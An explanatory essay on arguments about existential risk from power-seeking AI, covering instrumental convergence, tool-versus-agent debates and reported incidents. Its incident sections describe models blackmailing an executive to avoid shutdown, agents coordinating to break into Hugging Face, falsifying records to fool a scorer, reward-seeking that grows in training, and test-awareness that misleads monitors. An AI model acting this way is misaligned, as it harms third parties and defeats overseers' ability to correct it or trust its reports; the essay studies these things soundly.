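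The six premises also leave out some routes to the same outcome. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity, and a system that fell short of Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. Carlsmith thought these possibilities would add a percentage point or two. His estimate excludes other kinds of disaster, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, gave a probability of 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

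Soares thinks the argument should be reversed, because several things have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, similarly objected that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which the reader found far too confident. That objection depends on what someone considers the normal outcome. Carlsmith also had doubts in the other direction, because his scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

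### Would an agent seek power?

The reviewers disagreed especially sharply about whether alignment would be difficult, with Kokotajlo putting the probability at 75% and Thorstad at 0.1%. Much of this disagreement is about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems can use money to rent computers, and it can't prove anything if it is switched off. Money and survival would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to make paperclips. Both are forms of power, so agents with very different goals might all seek it.

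Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states this idea mathematically. He considers an agent that always maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because the agent's values are unknown, he treats its goals as randomly drawn, with no outcome favoured in advance. He counts the agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other situation, and other outcomes too.

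Suppose the agent can take a path that leads to outcome A or a path that lets it choose between A and nine other outcomes. The second path gives it more power because it leaves more options open. There is a 90% chance that the agent prefers one of the other nine outcomes to A and so takes the second path. If A is its favourite, both paths are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall, it chooses the path with more power 95% of the time. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with random goals is always more likely than not to choose power in this sense.

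He also proves a stronger result for situations where extra power helps with every goal, as more money or computing power might. In these situations, the agent is almost certain to choose power and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that is still running can do nothing and so achieve whatever would have happened after a shutdown.

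In real choices, gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition, in which a larger range of options counts as more power even if the options are different, but the result is much weaker. In his example, one path gives a fixed gamble that favours outcome 1, while the other lets the agent choose between two gambles that both favour outcome 2. The second path offers more choice, but an agent that prefers outcome 1 has no use for it, so agents with random goals choose each path half the time. Tarsney concludes that no such definition of power can rank every pair of options, which limits how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then bring about almost anything.

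Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind leave out the most important step. Power may increase an agent's chance of achieving a goal, but the agent may still not pursue power, or may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. He would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A catastrophe would require an agent that cared so little about people that it found permanently disempowering them acceptable.

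Tarsney's theorems don't rule out an agent with Thorstad's scruples. Taking control from humanity would give an agent many new options, but it would also remove every future in which humans stayed in charge. An agent that valued those futures highly enough would not take control. An agent with random goals probably wouldn't value them that much, but developers don't choose goals at random. Bales and colleagues argue that the debate as a whole depends on which goals future systems will actually have. Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

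The dispute is therefore about training. Thorstad accepts that reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation happen, but he thinks the well-known examples depend on very simple systems. He discusses Stuart Russell's imaginary AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

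A refusal in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task with real resources. An agent could also know what people value without caring about it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good" and "right". Still, language models are less likely to fail like the system in Russell's story, which follows its instructions so literally that the result is disastrous.

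### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that even a very capable system need not become powerful. They define *power* as the ability to change the world, which depends on more than intelligence. For example, a model trained to write excellent contracts can't sign one unless someone gives it the authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control.

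Organisations decide how much authority to give AI systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to give it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A system would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before being trusted with important ones. An AI that treated "make paperclips" as a reason to take over factories would have failed long before at simpler jobs, such as ordering office supplies. Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers to use protections common in other kinds of engineering, such as audits, monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic shut-offs. These protections can work even if nobody has solved alignment.

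Carlsmith agrees with part of this. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and notes that countries have restrained other technologies, such as human cloning. But a good record in minor jobs is poor evidence about a system that is deliberately behaving well. Such a system could work reliably for years after its release and seek power only when the chance of success was high enough. It might also gain power in ordinary ways, by selling useful services or by paying or persuading people to help, in which case careful organisations would have given it access themselves.

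If AI systems automate AI research, the risk could also rise because their abilities could grow faster than institutions can learn from failures. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends months on safety can lose ground to one that doesn't. However, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that a race needn't be hopeless. In his invented example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead alone and 10% if both hold back, so a country that believes its rival will hold back has a good reason to do the same.

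The case for containment is strongest if progress is gradual and failures are visible, and weakest if systems can hide their aims. The superforecasters' 5% probability of disempowerment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it is a judgment about how institutions will behave, so it is not independent evidence that they can cope.

### Are human-like agents safer?

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents, one kind of human-like agent, would be safer than the alternatives. A language agent is a program built around a language model. A user gives it an objective in ordinary words, the model writes a plan, and the program carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. The agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as text, so people can explain its behaviour much as they explain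 each other's.

This could help with several of the problems that worry Carlsmith. A user can describe a goal in a sentence and rely on the model's common sense, without turning human values into a numerical reward. The goal is also written down from the start, so it doesn't have to emerge unpredictably during training. An overseer can read the agent's plan to see what it intends. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards and whose goals are hidden in millions of numbers.

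The written plan may not be the real cause of the agent's behaviour, though. A language model writes and interprets the plan, and it could have tendencies that the plan never shows. A model with a hidden objective, for example, could write a harmless-looking plan for its overseer. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, which brings back the danger of rewarding the wrong behaviour. Today's agents are therefore a mixture of the language agents and reinforcement learning agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared.

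Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give another argument for human-likeness. They think that an AI with truly general intelligence would reflect on its aims and seek ethical consistency, so it wouldn't keep pursuing an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection changing their goals. Thorstad's bank example has the same limitation, because although most people don't want to rule the world, a few intelligent people have tried.

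Whether human-likeness raises or lowers the risk depends on which human features an agent has. Moral understanding and readable reasons should make it safer, provided they guide what it does. Lasting goals make it more dangerous, because an agent with only short-term goals has little use for power that would take years to acquire. Understanding its own situation adds to the danger too, since a system can't plan to avoid a shutdown without some idea of what a shutdown is. Being a single, unified agent matters less than is usually assumed. Carlsmith thinks that copies of one system might coordinate better than groups of people do, and that even AI systems with fairly different goals could cooperate against humans.

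## What tests and incidents show about agents acting against instructions

When Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his premises in 2021, he had almost no examples of AI agents working alone on long tasks. Researchers now have some, from staged tests and real break-ins. The examples are hard to interpret because the same misbehaviour can have different causes. An agent may have a lasting goal of its own, it may be pursuing an assigned task recklessly, or its operators may have made a mistake, such as leaving it connected to the internet.

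The probability of a catastrophe depends partly on why an agent acts against instructions. If it has lasting goals, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may be waiting for a better chance. A reckless agent is more likely to cause serious accidents, but its recklessness tends to show early, and it has no reason to continue once the task is over. If operators' mistakes fully explain the behavior, better engineering can lower the risk.

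### Blackmail at a fictional company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 language models from several developers harmless business goals and access to email at fictional companies (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

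Lynch and colleagues concluded that models from every developer they tested would sometimes act against an employer when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. They knew of no such case in real use. They also acknowledged that their tests gave the models few options besides failure or harm, and that mentioning an executive's affair so close to the threat of replacement may have suggested blackmail.

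That hint could explain much of the behavior. Language models learn partly from stories, and in a story where a doomed machine discovers a secret, the obvious next step is for the machine to use it to save itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human intentions behind them.

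The 96% rate applies only when a model faces a threat, knows a damaging secret and has no better option. The experiments do not show how often that happens in ordinary use. They are also weak evidence of lasting goals, because the researchers supplied the goals and the threats. They do show that safety training had not made such behaviour impossible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way, so many of the agents had an impossible task. Hundreds of agents ended up attacking Hugging Face.

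Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave notes for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

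Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the secret code for any of their tasks. They held back from using it because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes.

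The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. Instrumental convergence predicts the broader interest.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried.

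Agents also falsified the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, which were meant to deceive the scorer. All the false entries that METR found were small tests. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, although some agents gave malicious uploads innocent-looking descriptions.

*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, treats the break-in mainly as a containment failure that ordinary security practices could have prevented. This reading has a lot of merit, since impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat and the shared store gave them a way to cooperate. But poor containment doesn't explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined an attack that many recognised as forbidden. The message board also wasn't a one-off, since OpenAI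 had wiped an earlier one on 6 July and new agents built another two days later.

It remains unclear whether the agents had goals of their own. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Most of the evidence fits the reader's explanation, since OpenAI gave the agents the aim of passing the test.

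The agents' loyalty to each other fits it less well. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and would help only the others. One agreed to give up its large remaining budget after other agents urged it to "sacrifice". OpenAI had apparently trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this, but the inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose. Whatever the cause, it is a real example of copies of one system coordinating well, as Carlsmith suggested they might.

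The inquiry had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR states that no unacknowledged cuts affected its conclusions. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically.

### Four incidents involving Claude

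OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The company later identified a fourth, and a scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In every case, Claude was attempting an exercise built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

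| Model | What it did | What it appeared to believe | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The internet was a replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |
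| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, then took control of an outsider's machine | The machine was part of the exercise | It ran out of budget |

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing real systems as part of a simulation. It revised that view in September 2026 and now blames recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

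Much of the evidence comes from replaying parts of the incidents with changes. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown separately each piece of evidence the model had seen, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from using that route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

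Other replays are evidence against the models having lasting goals of their own. When researchers told the internal research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during the real incident, but the quit command didn't work. Opus 4.7 kept engaging with the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, but in none after researchers added an operator's note prohibiting access. These models seem to have kept going because they had a task and no accepted way to stop.

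Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But a separate test makes it harder to blame configuration alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Training may have contributed too. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't succeed. Employees found a version without those tasks much more usable, so the company chose that one, which it now considers a mistake. Carlsmith's alignment premise depends on this kind of choice, where the less safe system is more attractive to deploy.

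The likelihood of such behaviour depends heavily on the conditions. The original search found break-ins in six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. That figure is probably too high for a typical exercise of this sort, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use, so neither figure gives the chance of a break-in there.

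### Learning to please the grader

Training might also give a model the more general aim of getting a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

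The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated these two aims by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and faced a choice between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The measure of reward-seeking was

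gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when it rewards honesty)

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have a negative gap, because it would break more promises when the leaders wanted completion. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

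| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test that tempted the models to falsify reports gave a similar result. The team also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users' and leaders' preferences changed much less.

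Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend. These included the possibilities that the invented documents changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, or that the late version absorbed the documents better. However, the trend comes from one training run and mostly short, simple tasks. The tested versions also had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply directly to the o3 that customers used.

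This is the closest any of the evidence comes to showing a lasting goal, since the same preference appeared in different tasks and grew stronger with training. Such a preference would also fit the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with a scorer that didn't exist. But the experiment can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. A model that wants only a high score has little use for most kinds of power, although it would benefit from controlling the scoring process.

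Reward-seeking makes alignment harder to achieve and to confirm. If a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it scores well in training, and training cannot penalise its reason for behaving well. Its behaviour is then hard to predict when no grader is present.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that tries to please graders has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 30% of tasks it believes are real but only 3% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 16.5%. If a newer version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to about 4%, even though its behaviour in real tasks hasn't improved.

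Højmark and colleagues saw models reason in this way. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it expected the test to reward that choice. Models don't always write such reasoning down. The team cites a May 2026 Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity contained signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

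In the blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was being tested.

In September 2026 Anthropic found the opposite pattern in its simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%, and all three did so only when they treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed whoever it encountered there as bots or actors. The environment really was a simulation, so some of this behaviour may not carry over to real systems. Suspicion of a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so researchers can't correct for it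 by adjusting every result in the same direction.

None of the eight released Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of the incident, while a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is one of the most encouraging results, but it is weaker evidence because the prompt told the models that they were in an evaluation. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks of Mythos 5 also gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

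A model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can also mislead its overseers. During the real incident, one of the company's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Which steps of the argument have evidence

Direct evidence now supports several early steps in the argument about agents. Companies have built agents that can work for days, break into real systems and divide work among hundreds of copies. The o3 experiments show that training can produce an aim its developers didn't intend. At Hugging Face, agents sought credentials and access that they knew were outside their task, and falsified records to get past an automated check. This is small-scale power-seeking, far short of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's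 premise.

There is no comparable evidence that an agent has carried a goal of its own from one task to another, or has behaved well for a long time while waiting for a chance to seize power, but a patient agent would leave no such evidence.

There is no direct evidence for the final steps, in which agents permanently disempower humanity and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. No agent in these incidents kept its access once people set out to remove it. Hugging Face locked the agents out two days after the main attack began, and the public software library that Mythos 5 had used took down the model's malicious package in less than an hour. In both cases, the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

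## Why tools are turned into agents

The language models that broke into Hugging Face were agents only because they had permission to run commands. If people usually grant such permission, a forecast of harm from tools has to account for agents, and nobody can estimate the probabilities of the two risks separately.

### Plans that users can't check

Karnofsky thought a tool was safe because it would explain its best plan and leave the decision to a person. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky objected that this description leaves out several unsolved problems. The program has to work out what its user wants, predict the consequences of each action, search for a good plan and explain it. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A more general planner wouldn't check every plan either, so it would recommend whichever good one its search method happened to find.

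Explaining the plan may be just as hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a search through billions of possible continuations. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted.

Rewarding the program for explanations that people understand and that turn out to be accurate creates other problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program says that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true. If developers reward good outcomes instead of accurate predictions, the program may tell people falsehoods that lead them to act as it prefers.

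The protein is less worrying because a laboratory can test it before anyone takes it, whereas nobody can test a plan to win a war before using it. Karnofsky's safeguard is therefore weakest for the plans with the largest consequences.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software already works as a tool. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without a person approving each action. People tend to notice software that prompts them for decisions, but programmers leave the human out whenever human advice isn't worth the trouble of getting it. He left open whether a planning tool might still be the best design.

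### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes another problem, which could arise even if the tool explains everything clearly. Suppose a hospital asks a tool how best to use the hospital's resources to cut waiting times. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may schedule patients better than any manager. The best plan may then be to put the tool in charge of appointments. Armstrong thinks this holds for almost any goal, and more strongly the more intelligent the tool is. Even a plan that doesn't mention an agent might lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so reliably, that it would in effect be in charge.

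One reader suggested telling the tool to do a limited task and stop. Another replied that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, that plan can still turn it into an agent. The discussion showed that the argument works in a toy example, but not how far it extends to real systems. A hospital can also reject the plan, or tell the tool to count any loss of human oversight against a plan.

But a manager could easily have the same idea without the tool's help. Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

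### Gwern's two claims

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more economically than tools and that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent.

The economic claim is that users often prefer a tool that acts for them. A driver who uses Google Maps to get somewhere, for example, would often prefer a car that drove there itself. Waiting for human approval also limits speed. If human review takes up a share *r* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/*r* times as fast. If staff account for half the time a trading firm takes to make a decision, speeding up the other steps can at most double the firm's speed.

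Human input may also stop improving a tool's results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

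The argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools is based on how they learn. A robot arm needs examples of successful grips, and random movements would include hardly any. A system that can try a movement, see how well it worked and try a better one will learn much faster. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions those games never contained.

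Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It doesn't show how large any advantage would be, and it doesn't account for limited computing budgets, although Gwern concedes that training an agent can take much more computing power.

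A bigger weakness is that Gwern defines "action" too broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an image to process and a training program's choice of its next training example. These choices can make a system more capable without giving it any power over the outside world. For example, AlphaGo learned by acting, but a player can ask it for a move and ignore the answer.

A company could train a system by trial and error and still use it as a tool. But that tool might have an aim that shapes its answers, since the o3 experiments suggest that rewarding a model can give it one.

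### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, but the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak thinks a language model can supply intelligence in the same way. Developers use most of their computing power for *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict how a text continues. A little further training, or even a suitable prompt, can turn the predictor into an agent.

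In the comments, Barak put the predictor's share of the computing power at 99.9% for models like GPT-3.5. A large model needs a huge number of small corrections, and getting them all by acting and waiting for a reward would take far too long. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them. But if many agents can use the same predictor, he thinks many agents with competing goals are more likely than a single dominant one, though he says having many "might not be safer".

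A reader objected, much as Tallinn had in 2011, that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent, and added that competition would push people to do it. Barak's argument doesn't rule this out, since a thin layer of agency is easy to add.

### How companies train and use agents now

The training that follows pre-training no longer always takes a small share of the total computing power. Most of the growth has been in reinforcement learning, often on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. The software company Cursor built its coding agent Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an existing model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, this later training took more computing power than pre-training the base model, so the share that Barak had put at about 0.1% was more than half.

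Other companies have moved in the same direction. SemiAnalysis' industry analysis *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training after the base model was finished. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps several large developers train models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning for completing tasks. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) predicts that training models to use tools and work as agents will take up an even larger share of computing power.

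A stage of training that uses a large share of the computing power may not contribute a large share of the intelligence. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could control everything a model learned. They trained language models of different sizes on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

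The models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, as Barak would expect. But the best share of the training budget to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for one small model. On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, they sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, though they also reinforced some wrong moves.

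A further result supports Barak's view. Reinforcement learning made the larger models more likely to solve a puzzle on one attempt, but hardly changed their chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Much of the gain therefore came from using existing ability more reliably. All the models tested were small and the puzzles had a single right answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also notes that data on how reinforcement learning scales is limited even for leading models.

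Barak's idea that many agents can share one predictor has held up better than his percentage. Cursor built Composer 2.5, a later coding agent, on Kimi 2.5, which anyone can download, so another company could build a different agent on the same model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the model further on code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulation of the software the agent would work in.

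Gwern's economic claim has the strongest support, because companies now sell agents and customers buy them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes this to demand from users and investors. It also argues that training AIs on longer and harder tasks makes them take more initiative, whether or not developers want a docile tool.

But people often use agents as tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, yet the most common use was preparing malicious software. Only 54 users (6.5%) used AI to help them move through a network after breaking in. Counting the agents that companies sell would therefore overstate how much control people have handed over to AI.

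### Levels of autonomy

A scale with several levels describes AI systems better than a division into tools and agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels by what the AI model controls within a program. The examples in the table are invented and concern a shop's email.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
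| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Drafts a reply for an employee to read |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program follows | Sends a message to billing or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what inputs | Looks up a particular customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Finds the order, issues a refund and replies |
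| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program to handle all refunds |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as users cede more control. For example, an employee can correct a mistaken draft before it does harm, but an agent working through many steps may build on its own mistake. If each step is right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent will complete a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time. They recommend that developers keep some human control and avoid the highest level of autonomy.

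The paper's conclusion is based on claims about agents from products, surveys, case studies and news articles, and on reasoning about how each benefit and risk would change with autonomy. It doesn't measure how often harm occurred at each level of autonomy. The scale also leaves out what a system can access. A fully autonomous agent on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than a simpler one that can make payments from a bank. Coding agents that write and run their own programs are now ordinary products, so companies have already passed the limit the paper proposed.

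### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

The operators built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. After someone entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. Once a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tested what they gave access to and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. People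 made the final decision about what to take.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside experts questioned how autonomous the attack was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, called it "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, and found the 90% figure hard to accept. Anthropic's own head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, described the attack more modestly in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had done the hardest part, building the system, and that the attack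 was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

The campaign is hard to place on the scale that Mitchell and colleagues propose. Claude wrote and ran new code, as systems at the top level do, but it also waited for human approval, which those systems are not supposed to do.

Gwern's argument about speed matters more when the person accounts for a larger share of the total time. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If Claude took an hour and the person took ten minutes, removing the person would have made that stage only 17% faster. If Claude were ten times as fast, removing the person would make the stage 2.7 times as fast. The benefit would also be larger if the AI had to wait for someone to return to work, and Klein noted that these operators kept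 office hours and took weekends off.

An assessor of misuse and an assessor of misalignment would take different evidence from the campaign.

| Fact about the campaign | For an estimate of misuse | For an estimate of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| People chose the targets | Counts as intent and about 30 attempts | No sign of an aim of the AI's own |
| AI did most of the tactical work | One group can make more attempts | Agents have some of the skills needed to gain power |
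| Operators lied about the purpose | Safeguards failed against deception | Claude pursued a false purpose, not a hidden one |
| Claude invented some results | Lowers the chance of success | A sign of unreliability, not of power-seeking |
| A handful of intrusions succeeded | Far below a million deaths | Far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage |

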